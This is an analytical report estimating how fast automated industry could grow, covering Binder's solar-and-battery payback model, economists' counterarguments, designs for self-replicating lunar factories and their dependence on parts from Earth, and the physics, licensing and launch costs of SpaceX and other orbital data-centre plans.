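Most of a modern solar panel's mass protects it from 25 years of weather. Binder's design, which he developed with help from the AI model Claude, lasts one year. It is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which machines unroll and staple to the ground. The film has two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing material half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, between its plastic sheets. Iron-air batteries store power for the night, and aluminium cables carry it 1,000 kilometres. If the materials take as much energy to make as they do today, the whole system generates the energy used to build it in about 10 days.

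Fast growth lengthens the payback time, as Shulman pointed out, because factories have little time to repay the energy used to build them. For the 1,000-kilometre system with storage, Binder's energy payback time in days becomes

10.4 + 154 × g

where g is the growth rate per day. The system can't grow faster than one divided by its payback time. Setting g equal to 1 ÷ (10.4 + 154g) gives about 0.054 a day, a payback time of nearly 19 days and a doubling every 13. The time needed to build the factories and process the materials raises the doubling time to about 16 days. Across all four designs Binder considers, with and without storage and long cables, the figure stays between about ten days and a month, even when every link in the supply chain adds twelve days of transport and waiting.

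This is a limit on energy production under very favourable assumptions. No company makes these perovskite panels at scale. The best laboratory cells of this type have reached 28% efficiency, and Binder assumes that finished panels could reach about 25% and survive a year outdoors. Researchers have tested one catalyst in the batteries for only a few hundred hours. Binder also assumes abundant robots, factories close together and materials that arrive exactly when needed.

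Even if engineers solved all of these problems, other industries might hold growth back. In Binder's model of an automated economy with present technology, making energy free raises the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because steel and machine tools then limit growth. He thinks mining and smelting could probably keep pace with a much faster energy sector, but he is less sure about robots, vehicles and chips, which have long supply chains. A doubling time of weeks is a lower limit set by energy physics, and it would be a mistake to use it as a forecast in the estimate.

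### A second estimate and the case for acceleration

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson and Hadshar, also estimates an initial doubling time of about a year, using two simpler methods.

One way to estimate the doubling time is to compare the value of what factories produce with the value of the factories themselves. In 2022, each dollar of physical capital in US manufacturing produced about 48 cents of value, so capital would take about two years to produce its own worth. Construction time and labour costs would lengthen this, but running factories at night would offset them. One guess is that skilled AI management could then double or even quadruple productivity, which would cut the doubling time to roughly a year or less.

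The other estimate starts with a robot that costs $100,000. If it works three times as many hours as a person and twice as well, it does $240,000 of work a year and pays for itself in five months. But that price assumes factories that spread their cost over about ten years. To double the robot stock in a year, owners must recover that cost within the year, which makes the factory part of the price about ten times larger. Rushed construction also costs more. These corrections raise the estimate to one or two years, and cheap AI design and management work lowers it to about one. The paper gives this estimate less weight.

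The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it would be if the two estimates were independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and his colleague Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the first route, and both estimates use US figures for capital and output.

Forethought also expects a one-off gain before robots can do everything. AI systems could watch human workers through phones or sensors and coach them, reorganise whole companies, and direct former office workers into manual jobs. Forethought estimates that the combined effect would be to raise physical output about tenfold. That is hard to believe without a lot of new construction, since Binder's data show US utilities already running at 73% of capacity and mines at 85%. Better workers could raise output from existing power stations by perhaps a third.

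Growth may also speed up, because producers learn as they make more. If robots become half as expensive to make, the same effort produces twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. Forethought collects learning curves from many industries and finds that production usually has to double one to five times before costs halve, and three times for the economy as a whole. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and so on, ten doublings take about 5.4 years, compared with ten years at a constant rate.

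Automated industry can't keep doubling faster indefinitely, and Forethought looks to living things to estimate the limit. Some bacteria double within hours, but they are very simple. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, and both animals have brains that let them respond to their surroundings. Forethought concludes that machines might eventually double in days or weeks.

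The comparison shows that complex things can reproduce quickly, but it leaves out much of what industry would need. A fruit fly eats food that plants have already made, while a self-copying industry has to start from rock and sunlight. Algae start from sunlight and can double in a couple of hours, but Binder points out that they can't generate electricity or form large, stable structures.

Davidson and Hadshar expect industry's acceleration to lag behind the surge in AI ability, because building millions of robots would take years.

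### Why many economists expect slower growth

Most economists predict that AI will add at most a few percentage points to yearly growth. According to Binder, a widely cited estimate by a Nobel laureate puts the total gain to US GDP at about 1% over a decade because it holds AI ability essentially at its 2023 level.

The economists Jones and Tonetti make a stronger case. They allow machines to take over more and more tasks, in research as well as in production, and still find that growth accelerates very slowly. In an earlier version of their paper, output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. They attribute this to "weak links", tasks that people still do and that machines can't easily make up for by doing more of something else. For example, if a product needs two tasks that substitute poorly for each other (an elasticity of substitution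 of one half), speeding up one of them tenfold multiplies output by only 1.8, and even infinite speed would only double it.

Historical evidence also supports the argument. In the later version, Jones and Tonetti find that machines have become more productive at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. Overall economic growth has still been modest because the slow tasks hold everything else back.

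Binder replies that displaced workers can move to the tasks machines can't do. If machines do 19 tasks in 20, everyone can work on the last one, so output can grow about 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it needs more workers. He expects AI to learn the remaining tasks before then. If machines could do only three tasks in four, the limit would be fourfold, or two doublings. The limit therefore depends heavily on how much work is left for people and whether displaced workers can do it. Turning office workers into skilled electricians within a few years, for example, would be difficult.

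The two sides also measure different things. Jones and Tonetti's weak links can be anywhere in the economy, including law, medicine and childcare. Binder counts physical output and does not convert it into GDP, since goods that machines make in abundance become very cheap. An economy could double its output of steel and electricity while its GDP rises much less. The weak links that matter for the load on Earth are those in mining, construction, manufacturing and power supply.

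The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticises the AK model behind several fast-growth forecasts. In this model, output is proportional to capital, so doubling the number of machines always doubles output. Binder's tables work the same way, but with hundreds of sectors instead of one. This proportionality fails when something industry can't make more of runs short, such as good land or rich ore. Binder tests this for mining by raising its capital costs. Land and waste heat, which matter most for the claim that AI growth need not strain people's resources, require a separate calculation.

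### Chips, permits and buyers

Some people who expect rapid growth think chips will limit it. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that chip production is so complex, and the waits for equipment so long, that even much more spending might not double it every year. Another thought the difficulty might apply mainly to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the light-based printing process for the most advanced chips.

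Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chip-making is a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, even with pessimistic cost estimates, and that companies could make up for long waits by starting more production early. He added that he hadn't studied the question in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden in one of his larger sectors. His answer assumes that AI needs about as much computation as a human brain. If it needed a thousand times as much, he accepts that growth could slow sharply until costs fell.

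The objection matters more for the AI workforce than for industry in general. Advanced memory and packaging already limit AI chip production, so industry might double every year or two while the stock of AI chips grows more slowly. AI's demand for power would then grow more slowly than that of the rest of the automated economy, so robots and factories would use a larger share of the power.

Permits can also slow growth. An effective delay of two years on every building, with none on equipment, would cut the growth rate of Binder's round-the-clock economy from 0.79 to 0.49 a year, a doubling every 17 months. Time spent waiting for a permit slows growth less than time spent building, because a company can apply early and buy its steel later. Government limits on the number of power stations or mines would slow growth much more. Binder thinks governments will slow the build-out but struggle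 to stop it, since any country that allowed it would soon have a far larger economy. The episode summary for Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, describes roughly annual doubling "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". That may be true of global output, but competition could push construction into places with weak protections for land and water, increasing the pressure on people there.

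The remaining doubt is whether people would want that much output. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would be "buying a car every other day" if people remained in control. Others replied that arms races and projects to remake the world have no natural limit. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That ordinary demand alone would support more than three doublings, by which time the load on Earth would already be very large.

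### When the clock starts

Binder's calculation depends on machines being able to do essentially all the work in the industrial supply chain. He writes that current AI systems are "not close" to doing all the work people can, and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. He treats the date of full automation as unknown, perhaps 2030 or perhaps 2050, and argues that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that it won't happen. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was.

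Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve measures of the US economy and reports "no decisive evidence of takeoff at present". This is weak evidence against Binder, because he predicts fast growth only after full automation, but it gives no reason to apply his growth rates now.

An estimate should therefore count automated industrial growth from the date when machines can build and run mines, factories and power stations almost unaided. It should allow about four or five years for the first doubling of energy output and use the shorter doubling times only after that. Until machines can do this work, recent growth rates are a better guide. Forethought notes that the number of robots in the world took six years to double most recently.

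## How fast self-replicating industry in space can grow

Automated industry on Earth would grow out of existing mines, mills and power stations, but industry in space has to start from a seed that rockets can carry. Engineers have proposed several designs since 1980, with widely different seeds and doubling times. Each design depends on some technology that nobody had demonstrated when it was proposed.

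### The NASA factory of 1980

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a NASA summer study that proposed landing a 100-tonne "seed" factory on the Moon that would build copies of itself from lunar soil. The team expected it to increase the world's industrial output without further burdening Earth's energy and resources, which is close to the claim this estimate tests.

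The idea goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who imagined a machine surrounded by spare parts. It would follow instructions on a tape, pick out the right parts, join them into a copy of itself and then copy the tape. The NASA team found no logical contradiction in this, but noted that von Neumann's machine starts with ready-made parts, while a lunar factory has to make them out of soil.

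In Freitas and Zachary's (1981) factory design, robots would melt soil into basalt slabs to make a floor 120 metres across, then strip-mine the ground around it. Chemical plants would separate metals and other elements from the soil, and machines would cast parts and cut them with lasers. Robots would assemble the parts under a roof of solar cells. After a year of unpacking and construction, the factory would make 100 tonnes of its own machinery a year. It would use about 1.7 megawatts, with estimates ranging from 0.47 to 11.5.

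The seed mass and the one-year copying time were both partly choices. Freitas and Zachary picked 100 tonnes because four Apollo missions could have landed roughly that much, and because some equipment, such as the acid plants that extract metals, already seemed close to its minimum practical size. They picked one year as a trial value, then checked that the machines' masses and power needs were consistent with it. They describe the result as a proof of principle with crude numbers.

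Growth also depends on how soon new machines start work. If the factory finishes a whole copy before the copy produces anything, its mass doubles once a year. If all the machines work together on each new copy, growth approaches a continuous rate of 100% a year, doubling the mass every 8.3 months. Freitas and Zachary assume the faster growth when they project an output of more than 4 billion tonnes a year after 18 years, roughly the world's industrial output at the time. If the factory doubled once a year after the year of construction, it would make about 13 million tonnes a year by then, or 300 times less.

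### Starting with less than a factory

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) describes a plan that starts by landing only part of a factory. The first shipment weighs 7.7 tonnes and contains excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three robots that people on Earth steer by remote control. This equipment can't copy itself, but it makes cruder machines, 2.5 times as heavy as the originals, out of poor alloys, and those machines make better ones. By the sixth generation, the industry makes everything it needs, including computer chips.

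In the slow version, 12 tonnes landed over about 20 years grow into 156 tonnes of equipment. In the fast version, 41 tonnes grow into as much as 40,000 tonnes, with 100,000 robots. The slow version runs the printers at half their maximum output to keep imports small until electronics can be made on the Moon.

Each set of machines makes at most two new sets a year, so the industry can at most triple each year, which means doubling every 7.6 months. Metzger and colleagues extend the tripling beyond the end of their model and find that the industry would use more energy than the United States within another 11 years.

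These results depend on a few uncertain inputs. The main projections are based on each printer making half a kilogram of parts an hour, but commercial printers of the time made only 0.10 to 0.15. At those speeds a generation could last ten years instead of two. Metzger and colleagues expect that printing moulds and casting most parts would solve this. Sunlight matters even more. If the machines have power for 40% of the lunar day-night cycle instead of 70%, the industry ends up more than ten times smaller. If the robots work three times more slowly, the mass landed rises to about 83 tonnes, or the programme takes another six to eight years.

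Energy use may be another weak point. The first set of machines uses about 16 kilowatt-hours of electricity for each kilogram of parts, while the NASA factory would use about 150. Metzger and colleagues' use of concentrated sunlight for heating may explain some of the gap. But even crude electrolysis of aluminium, only one step in making a part, takes about 22 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, according to Shubov (2021), *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*.

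### Factories with people, factories without chips

Shubov proposes factories run by people rather than fully automated ones. Astronauts would run a factory on Mercury, Mars or an asteroid, and operators on Earth would run one on the Moon. Earth would keep supplying the most complicated machinery. He says seed mass and doubling time determine whether such a factory is useful, but he doesn't estimate either for his own design. He allows about ten years for setup, then 10 to 12 doublings to reach several million tonnes and 20 to 50 gigawatts of power. This implies that growth starts from roughly 1,000 to 3,000 tonnes.

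He reports that a 25-tonne machine for making steel pipe produces its own weight in pipe in two days. He estimates that the whole chain of machines from raw metal to finished product would take 12 to 20 days to produce its own weight. So shaping metal need not limit growth to one doubling a year. Mining, refining, power supply and the parts that the factory can't make are more likely to slow growth.

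Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University, has tried to design machines without the parts that are hardest to make in space. Ellery's *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value* (2017) lists lunar substitutes for materials used in machines on Earth. Steel replaces aluminium, for example, and vacuum tubes made of nickel, tungsten and glass replace silicon chips. A 3D printer that could print its own motors and electronics as well as its frame would come close to copying itself.

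Ellery calculates that one such machine on the Moon would become about a million in six years. This assumes that each machine makes two copies every six months, so the number of machines triples in that time, which means it doubles every 3.8 months. The result depends heavily on that assumption. Twelve triplings turn one machine into about 530,000, but if each machine made only one copy every six months, there would be 4,096 after six years.

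### Taking Mercury apart

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a scenario that starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to mine rock, turn it into solar collectors and launch them into orbit around the Sun. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. Although it takes five years to turn rock into a working collector, the machines dismantle the whole planet in 31 years, removing most of its mass in the last four.

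Growth is this fast because a collector near the Sun very quickly generates as much energy as it took to make and launch. Sunlight at Mercury's distance is about 9,000 watts per square metre, so at the assumed efficiency of one third the first array delivers about 3 gigawatts. A tenth of that power is used to launch material, which takes 9 megajoules per kilogram, so it lifts about a million tonnes a year. Half of this becomes collectors weighing about 4 kilograms per square metre, so a year's launches provide about 130 times the first array's area. The finished swarm is about 55 doublings larger than the first array, which works out at one doubling every seven or eight months.

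The calculation covers energy but not the mass of the mines, refineries and launchers. If a tonne of equipment makes a tonne of product a year, as in the NASA design, the machinery for the first year would weigh about half a million tonnes. The real seed is therefore much larger than a square kilometre of panels.

Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering. They look for designs that known physics allows and that future engineers could plausibly build, and they assume that machines will eventually be able to do any task that people can. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* recommends this kind of work over guessing from how fast living things multiply. But Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that it is much easier to show that a machine is possible than to estimate when anyone could build it or whether anyone ever will.

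Doubling time depends heavily on the design, and one slow step can set it for the whole system. A 500-tonne space probe that Freitas designed in 1980 would take 500 years to copy itself, largely because it gathers fuel so slowly.

| Design | Seed | Closure | Doubling time | Assumed but not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA study, 1980 | 100 tonnes | Full, as a goal | 8 to 12 months | A factory this small can make all its own parts |
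| Metzger and colleagues | 12 to 41 tonnes, landed in stages | Rises to 100% by the sixth generation | 7.6 months at best | Faster printing, robots that work alone, a lunar chip plant |
| Shubov | About 1,000 to 3,000 tonnes implied | Partial | No estimate | Refining in space, a working system for making parts |
| Ellery | One machine | Close to 100% | 3.8 months | Printed electronics, a fully printed motor |
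| Armstrong and Sandberg | One square kilometre of panels, plus machinery | Full, by assumption | 7 to 8 months on average | Full automation of mining, refining and launch |

### The parts that have to come from Earth

Closure is hard to achieve because every machine in a factory contains parts, and making those parts may take more machines, which have parts of their own. Freitas and Zachary write that this process ends, and the factory can be finite, if making each part requires, on average, less than one new kind of part. Otherwise, the list of parts never ends. They thought full closure was possible because industry on Earth already makes all its own machines, but wrote that nobody knew how small such an economy could be.

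Full closure also requires enough energy and the information to run everything, in addition to materials. People on Earth could supply the information by remote control, as Metzger and colleagues plan for the early generations. A large AI workforce would make this much easier, since AIs on the Moon could run the robots without waiting 2.5 seconds for a signal to go to Earth and back. They would still need spare parts. *Are self replicating machines feasible* treats near-complete closure of matter, energy and information as the most critical issue for self-replication.

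Early studies of manufacturing in space, which did not involve self-copying factories, found that 90–96% closure was achievable. Freitas and Zachary call the remaining 4–10% "vitamin parts" and give microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as examples. Electronics make up about 5% of the mass of Metzger and colleagues' first shipment (390 kilograms of 7.7 tonnes), so a lunar factory that made everything except its electronics would have about 95% closure.

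Chips are the hardest of these parts to make in space. They are light, so the first few tonnes are cheap to send from Earth, but the equipment that makes them is heavy and complicated. Metzger and colleagues calculate that launching chips alone would become too expensive within a few decades of exponential growth. They plan to make 90% of the electronics on the Moon in the third generation, 95% in the fourth, 99% in the fifth and all of them in the sixth.

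Vacuum tubes might control Ellery's robots, but they can't replace modern AI chips. If industry in space took over AI's computing, chips would be its main product as well as a component of its own machines. A lunar factory that can't make chips could supply power, shelter and cooling for computers, but the computers would still have to come from Earth.

Low closure limits growth because the factory needs more parts from Earth as it gets bigger. Suppose a 100-tonne seed factory with 80% closure doubles every year. Its first doubling needs 20 tonnes of parts from Earth, which is easy to supply. Once the factory weighs a million tonnes, the next doubling needs 200,000 tonnes. Metzger and colleagues estimate that landing one kilogram near a lunar pole requires launching four kilograms into low Earth orbit, so delivering those parts there would require launching 800,000 tonnes.

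SpaceX's plan for hourly Starship flights carrying 200 tonnes each would put about 1.75 million tonnes into orbit a year, enough to land about 440,000 tonnes on the Moon. At 80% closure, those parts would let the factory add 2.2 million tonnes a year. The factory reaches this limit after about 14 years, when it weighs 2.2 million tonnes, and then grows by the same amount every year instead of doubling. It would need about 4,600 years to reach 10 billion tonnes. The table gives the results for other levels of closure with the same seed, doubling time and rockets.

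| Closure | Size at which launches limit growth | Time to reach 10 billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.2 million tonnes | 4,600 years |
| 95% | 8.8 million tonnes | 1,160 years |
| 99% | 44 million tonnes | 250 years |
| 99.9% | 440 million tonnes | 44 years |
| 99.99% | 4.4 billion tonnes | 27 years |

The difference between 80% and 99% closure hardly matters for the first 14 years, but after that it determines whether space industry can become large at all. Rocket fleets could grow too, and propellant from lunar ice would reduce the four-to-one ratio, but factories on Earth would have to build the extra rockets and parts. At 80% closure, Earth would have to supply the most complicated 2 billion tonnes of machinery in an industry of 10 billion tonnes. An estimate of the Earth share should count those parts as load on Earth.

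### What a larger seed buys

With full closure, a 100-tonne seed would take about 27 doublings to grow into an industry of 10 billion tonnes, which is 100 million times its size (log2(100,000,000) is 26.6). At the NASA design's ratio of 17 kilowatts per tonne, that industry would use about 170 terawatts, or 17,000 times what the world's AI chips needed in January 2026. The factories would use much of that power themselves.

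A seed of a million tonnes is 10,000 times larger, which saves about 13 doublings.

| Doubling time | Time from 100 tonnes to 10 billion | Time from 1 million tonnes to 10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 6 months | 13 years | 7 years |
| 1 year | 27 years | 13 years |
| 2 years | 53 years | 27 years |

Whether the larger seed is worth sending depends on the doubling time. Landing a million tonnes would require launching 4 million tonnes, or 20,000 flights of 200 tonnes, which would take about 2.3 years at one flight an hour. If industry doubles every year, the larger seed saves 13 years and is well worth the wait. If it doubles every month, the larger seed saves only 13 months, and the small factory would outgrow it before the last rocket landed.

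Launching the seed would also be very expensive. Metzger and colleagues put the cost for a 100-tonne seed at about $4 billion, assuming $10,000 per kilogram to low Earth orbit. That excludes carrying it on to the Moon. Space Settlement Progress' *A vision for industry on the Moon* reports a "million-dollar-per-kilogram" cost for current lunar deliveries. At that rate, 100 tonnes would cost $100 billion and a million tonnes would cost $1,000 trillion, more than twice the value of the world's productive capital. A million-tonne seed will be unaffordable until landing costs fall at least a hundredfold, and probably much further.

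### How conditions in space compare with Earth

Sunlight is the main advantage of space, but it isn't constant everywhere. Most of the Moon has about two weeks of day followed by two weeks of night. Metzger and colleagues assume that solar panels can power the machines 40% of the time near the equator and 70% of the time on a few high points near the poles, where the Sun hardly sets. Orbits get steadier sunlight but have no soil to build with.

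Sites are free, and a strip mine on the Moon displaces no farms and uses up nobody's drinking water. No neighbours can object, and few permits are needed for now. Crowding could still slow growth. If factories spread over a flat surface and each can only build next to itself, those in the middle run out of room, and growth slows from exponential to quadratic. Freitas and Zachary reply that good transport lines could keep the inner factories supplied with materials.

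Lunar soil has plenty of oxygen, aluminium, iron and silicon, but very little hydrogen, carbon or nitrogen. Ice near the poles contains all three. Metzger and colleagues rely on it for plastics and rubber, but accept that it is limited and that industry would have to move to the asteroids as soon as possible. Shubov estimates that the Moon has 48 to 73 million tonnes of easily reached hydrogen at its poles. A 10-billion-tonne industry that was 1% hydrogen by mass would need 100 million tonnes, not counting rocket fuel.

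Freitas and Zachary give a formula for how much soil a factory must process to get enough of an element:

soil per kilogram of machinery = share of the element in the machinery ÷ (share in the soil × share that the process recovers)

Suppose an element makes up 2% of the machinery and 0.5% of the soil, and the chemical plant recovers 80% of it. The factory then has to process 5 kilograms of soil for every kilogram of machinery. If its excavators and chemical plants can handle only 2 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery, it gets 40% of the element it needs and has to import the rest. When the factory extracts all its elements from the same soil, the element that is scarcest relative to need determines how much soil it has to dig.

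Dust, heat and distance also make growth harder. Chip-making needs very clean rooms, so Metzger and colleagues set aside 80 tonnes of construction equipment, ten times the mass of their first shipment, to build dust-free laboratories. Without air or water to carry heat away, machines have to radiate it. Shubov cites a radiator that weighs 1 kilogram per kilowatt at 350°C. Cooler radiators have to be heavier, so one for chips that run at 60°C would weigh about 12 times as much, or 12,000 tonnes per gigawatt. Spare parts take days to reach the Moon and could take months or years to reach the asteroid belt.

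The lack of suppliers may matter most. A factory on Earth can buy the bearings and solvents it needs from other companies. Binder's model of an automated economy draws on hundreds of industries, while a lunar seed has to do the essential work of all of them with a few dozen kinds of machine. The seed can be much simpler than those industries because it serves no consumers and can use heavy, crude parts. But simple machines made of poor alloys take longer to copy themselves, an effect Metzger and colleagues include in their own model.

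Binder estimates that automated industry on Earth would take 9 to 14 months to double with today's methods, even with every supplier in place. The early generations of a lunar factory seem unlikely to double faster. One year is therefore a favourable assumption for the doubling time in space, and two years or more is easy to defend. Doubling in weeks or a few months would need production methods that do not exist yet, and industry on Earth could probably use many of them too.

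### What engineers have shown so far

Oxygen production is further along than the rest. Metzger and colleagues report that NASA built systems that extract oxygen from soil by heating it with hydrogen or carbon compounds, and that teams tested lunar chemical plants on Mauna Kea, a Hawaiian volcano, in 2008 and 2010. Engineers have also tested lunar excavators in the field. These tests took place on Earth, in air and under normal gravity. They are also well over a decade old, so engineers can do at least this much now.

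For metals, Metzger and colleagues could draw on published processes and some development work, and they expected the early products to be poor "mongrel alloys". For solar cells, they relied on two studies of how to make thin silicon cells from lunar materials. Shubov is more doubtful about the cells, because making them requires laying down layers of semiconductor less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick, which he thinks may be too complicated for a lunar base. He would ship the cells from Earth and make only their glass covers on the Moon. At a scale of several million tonnes, the factory would then depend on Earth for its power supply.

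Ellery had built motors with 3D-printed cores, and others with printed supports and coils, but hadn't yet printed a complete motor or any electronics. RepRap, a 3D printer he uses as a model, prints its own plastic parts, but people have to supply its motors, metal and circuits and assemble it. Robots have also helped to make robots for decades. Freitas and Zachary describe a Japanese factory, due to open in 1980, where industrial robots would build other robots with about 100 people supervising. That factory could buy everything it needed from the surrounding economy.

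Nobody had built a complete self-replicating factory by 2021, when Shubov wrote that such a machine might not be possible until people had already colonised the solar system. He may be too pessimistic, because he wrote before the recent growth in AI ability. He estimates that designing the system for making parts could take hundreds of thousands of expert-years, which a million AI copies of human ability could supply within months. But growth can't begin until the factory works, and adding AIs would not shorten some of the testing. Someone has to find out how machines wear in lunar dust, whether crude alloys crack after a hundred cold nights, and which parts fail first, and each answer takes a flight to the Moon and then a wait.

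## How soon data centres launched from Earth could help

A lunar factory needs years of testing before it can start to grow. Orbital data centres skip that step, because companies would build the satellites on Earth and launch them ready to run. Orbital data centres are also the only form of space capacity with a schedule. SpaceX plans its first launches for 2027, and its licence sets deadlines up to 2040.

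### How a satellite works as a data centre

In an ordinary low orbit, the satellite would spend about 40% of its time in Earth's shadow and need large batteries. Designers therefore prefer a "dawn-dusk" orbit, which passes near the poles and follows the line between day and night, keeping the satellite in steady sunlight. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) calculates that a solar panel there collects 3 to 5 times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on Earth.

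Cheap silicon panels wear out quickly in orbit. Forethought assumes they lose 8% of their power each year, which leaves 66% after five years, so a satellite has to start with about 1.6 kilowatts of panels for every kilowatt it will need by then. A satellite that runs 120 kilowatts of chips would need about 190 kilowatts of panels, which would cover about 1,000 square metres and weigh 2 tonnes if they resemble those on SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites.

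Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, which the satellite has to radiate away. The heat a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature (measured from absolute zero), so warm radiators can be much smaller than cool ones. Forethought calculated that a white panel at 20°C, radiating from both sides, would shed 633 watts per square metre after allowing for the sunlight and earthlight it absorbs. A reader discussing *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that white paint reflects sunlight but absorbs the heat Earth gives off, and that Forethought had treated the two alike. The corrected figure is 522 watts, which its author estimated would add about 1% to the total cost.

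With the same correction, a panel at 40°C sheds about 750 watts per square metre, so shedding 120 kilowatts would take 160 square metres of panel. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives the area of SpaceX's radiators as 110 square metres. If that figure counts only one side of each panel, the radiators would have to run at about 60°C, the top of the range Forethought thinks today's chips allow.

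A radiator's weight matters as much as its area. Radiators on the International Space Station, a 1990s design, shed about 13 watts per kilogram, so shedding 120 kilowatts would take 9 tonnes of them. Forethought expects carbon-fibre panels to shed at least 175 watts per kilogram, which would reduce the weight to about 0.7 tonnes. NASA has tested similar panels on the ground, but nobody has flown them at the size a data centre needs.

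Today's commercial laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits a second, far too little for training a large model, in which thousands of chips must constantly exchange results. Running a finished model is easier because each request can stay on one satellite or a few neighbouring ones. Forethought therefore expects orbital data centres to run finished models while most training stays on the ground, at least at first. That would still help, since running models takes about half of AI compute.

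Nobody can replace a broken chip in orbit. Forethought assumes that 9% of chips fail each year, as in a large cluster run by Meta, so 38% would be dead after five years, leaving their panels and radiators unused. *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that failures needing a technician run at 3–6% a year on Earth, which would mean losing 14–27% over five years in orbit. Neither estimate uses failure data from space. Robots might eventually make repairs, but the consultancy BCG expects that technology to take ten years or more to mature.

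### What companies plan to launch

The first satellite design for SpaceX's Starmind fleet, AI1, would supply its chips with about 120 kilowatts on average, according to Griessel's *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (2026). Mediasat's *SpaceX Gets Approval to Launch 1 Million Data Center Satellites* (2026) reports that SpaceX hopes to launch the first ones in the third quarter of 2027 and scale up in 2028. But its May filing for a stock market listing gave 2028 as the earliest date for deployment, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*.

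Later satellites may be larger. In October Michael Nicholls, a SpaceX executive, described satellites of about 250 kilowatts, working in groups of ten joined by links of 10 terabits a second, according to ETN's *Muskin hullussa visiossa AI-datakeskukset kommunikoivat 10 terabitin laserlinkeillä*. Nvidia is designing the computers with SpaceX and announced the platform, Kyber Galaxy, on 1 December, according to Wall's *The heart of Starmind* (2026).

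The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) granted SpaceX the million-satellite licence on 25 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) and Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026). CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* reports that to keep the licence, SpaceX must have one working satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and all one million by 2040.

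Most of the fleet also needs a second approval. The FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding space debris only for satellites below 600 kilometres, and SpaceX must file a final plan before it launches any higher, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026). A Russian news article, *Орбита не резиновая* (2026), reports that 998,240 of the satellites would fly between 686 and 1,002 kilometres. If so, SpaceX could launch at most 1,760 satellites under the present approval, totalling about 0.2 gigawatts.

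Higher orbits would also expose the chips to more radiation. At 550 kilometres, a shielded chip would absorb about 750 rads in five years. Google found the first memory errors in one of its AI chips at 2,000 rads and no permanent faults up to 15,000. At 800 kilometres the dose is 1,000 to 2,000 rads a year, and Forethought thinks chips between 800 and 1,000 kilometres would start to degrade within a year or two even with shielding. Google's favourable test results therefore don't cover the orbits where SpaceX wants to put much of its fleet.

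Collisions are another worry. Hugh Lewis of the University of Birmingham said in Daily Sabah's *SpaceX's Starmind* that even a 1% failure rate could leave thousands of dead satellites in orbit each year. SpaceX says it will test each satellite at a low altitude before raising it. It has warned investors that its plans for computing in orbit are unproven and may never make commercial sense, according to Via Satellite (2026).

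Google's Project Suncatcher, announced in November 2025, takes a different approach to linking satellites by flying them within about a kilometre of one another. Each would carry Google's own AI chips. Laser links work better over such short distances, and Google thinks each pair of satellites could exchange 1 to 2 terabits a second. The satellites would have to hold a tight formation and aim their lasers precisely. If this works, orbital data centres might be able to train models as well as run them.

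Starcloud, a start-up, launched a 60-kilogram satellite with one Nvidia H100 chip in 2025. It eventually wants to dock 40-megawatt modules to a central spine, which would avoid laser links between them, but nobody has assembled anything like that in space. Starcloud has asked the FCC to approve 88,000 satellites, and Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, has asked it to approve 51,600. A Chinese project called the Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 satellites in orbit and has run a language model on them.

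For now these projects are tiny. SpaceX itself aims to have 5 to 10 gigawatts of data centres on the ground by 2027, and putting even 5 gigawatts in orbit would take about 42,000 AI1 satellites.

### What it would cost

The case for computing in orbit rests mainly on the price of reaching it, which Forethought puts at about $1,500 per kilogram today. It estimates what SpaceX's Starship could achieve with a simple formula:

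cost per kilogram = (building cost ÷ number of flights + cost of each flight) ÷ payload

Forethought assumes that a booster costs $60 million, the upper stage, called the ship, costs $30 million, and each flight costs another $5 million. If both fly ten times, a launch costs $14 million, or $93 per kilogram with a payload of 150 tonnes. Twenty-five flights each would bring that down to about $51. If SpaceX flies the booster ten times but throws the ship away after each launch, the cost is $228 per kilogram, even though a ship that doesn't have to land can carry 180 tonnes. These are SpaceX's costs, and it could charge other companies much more.

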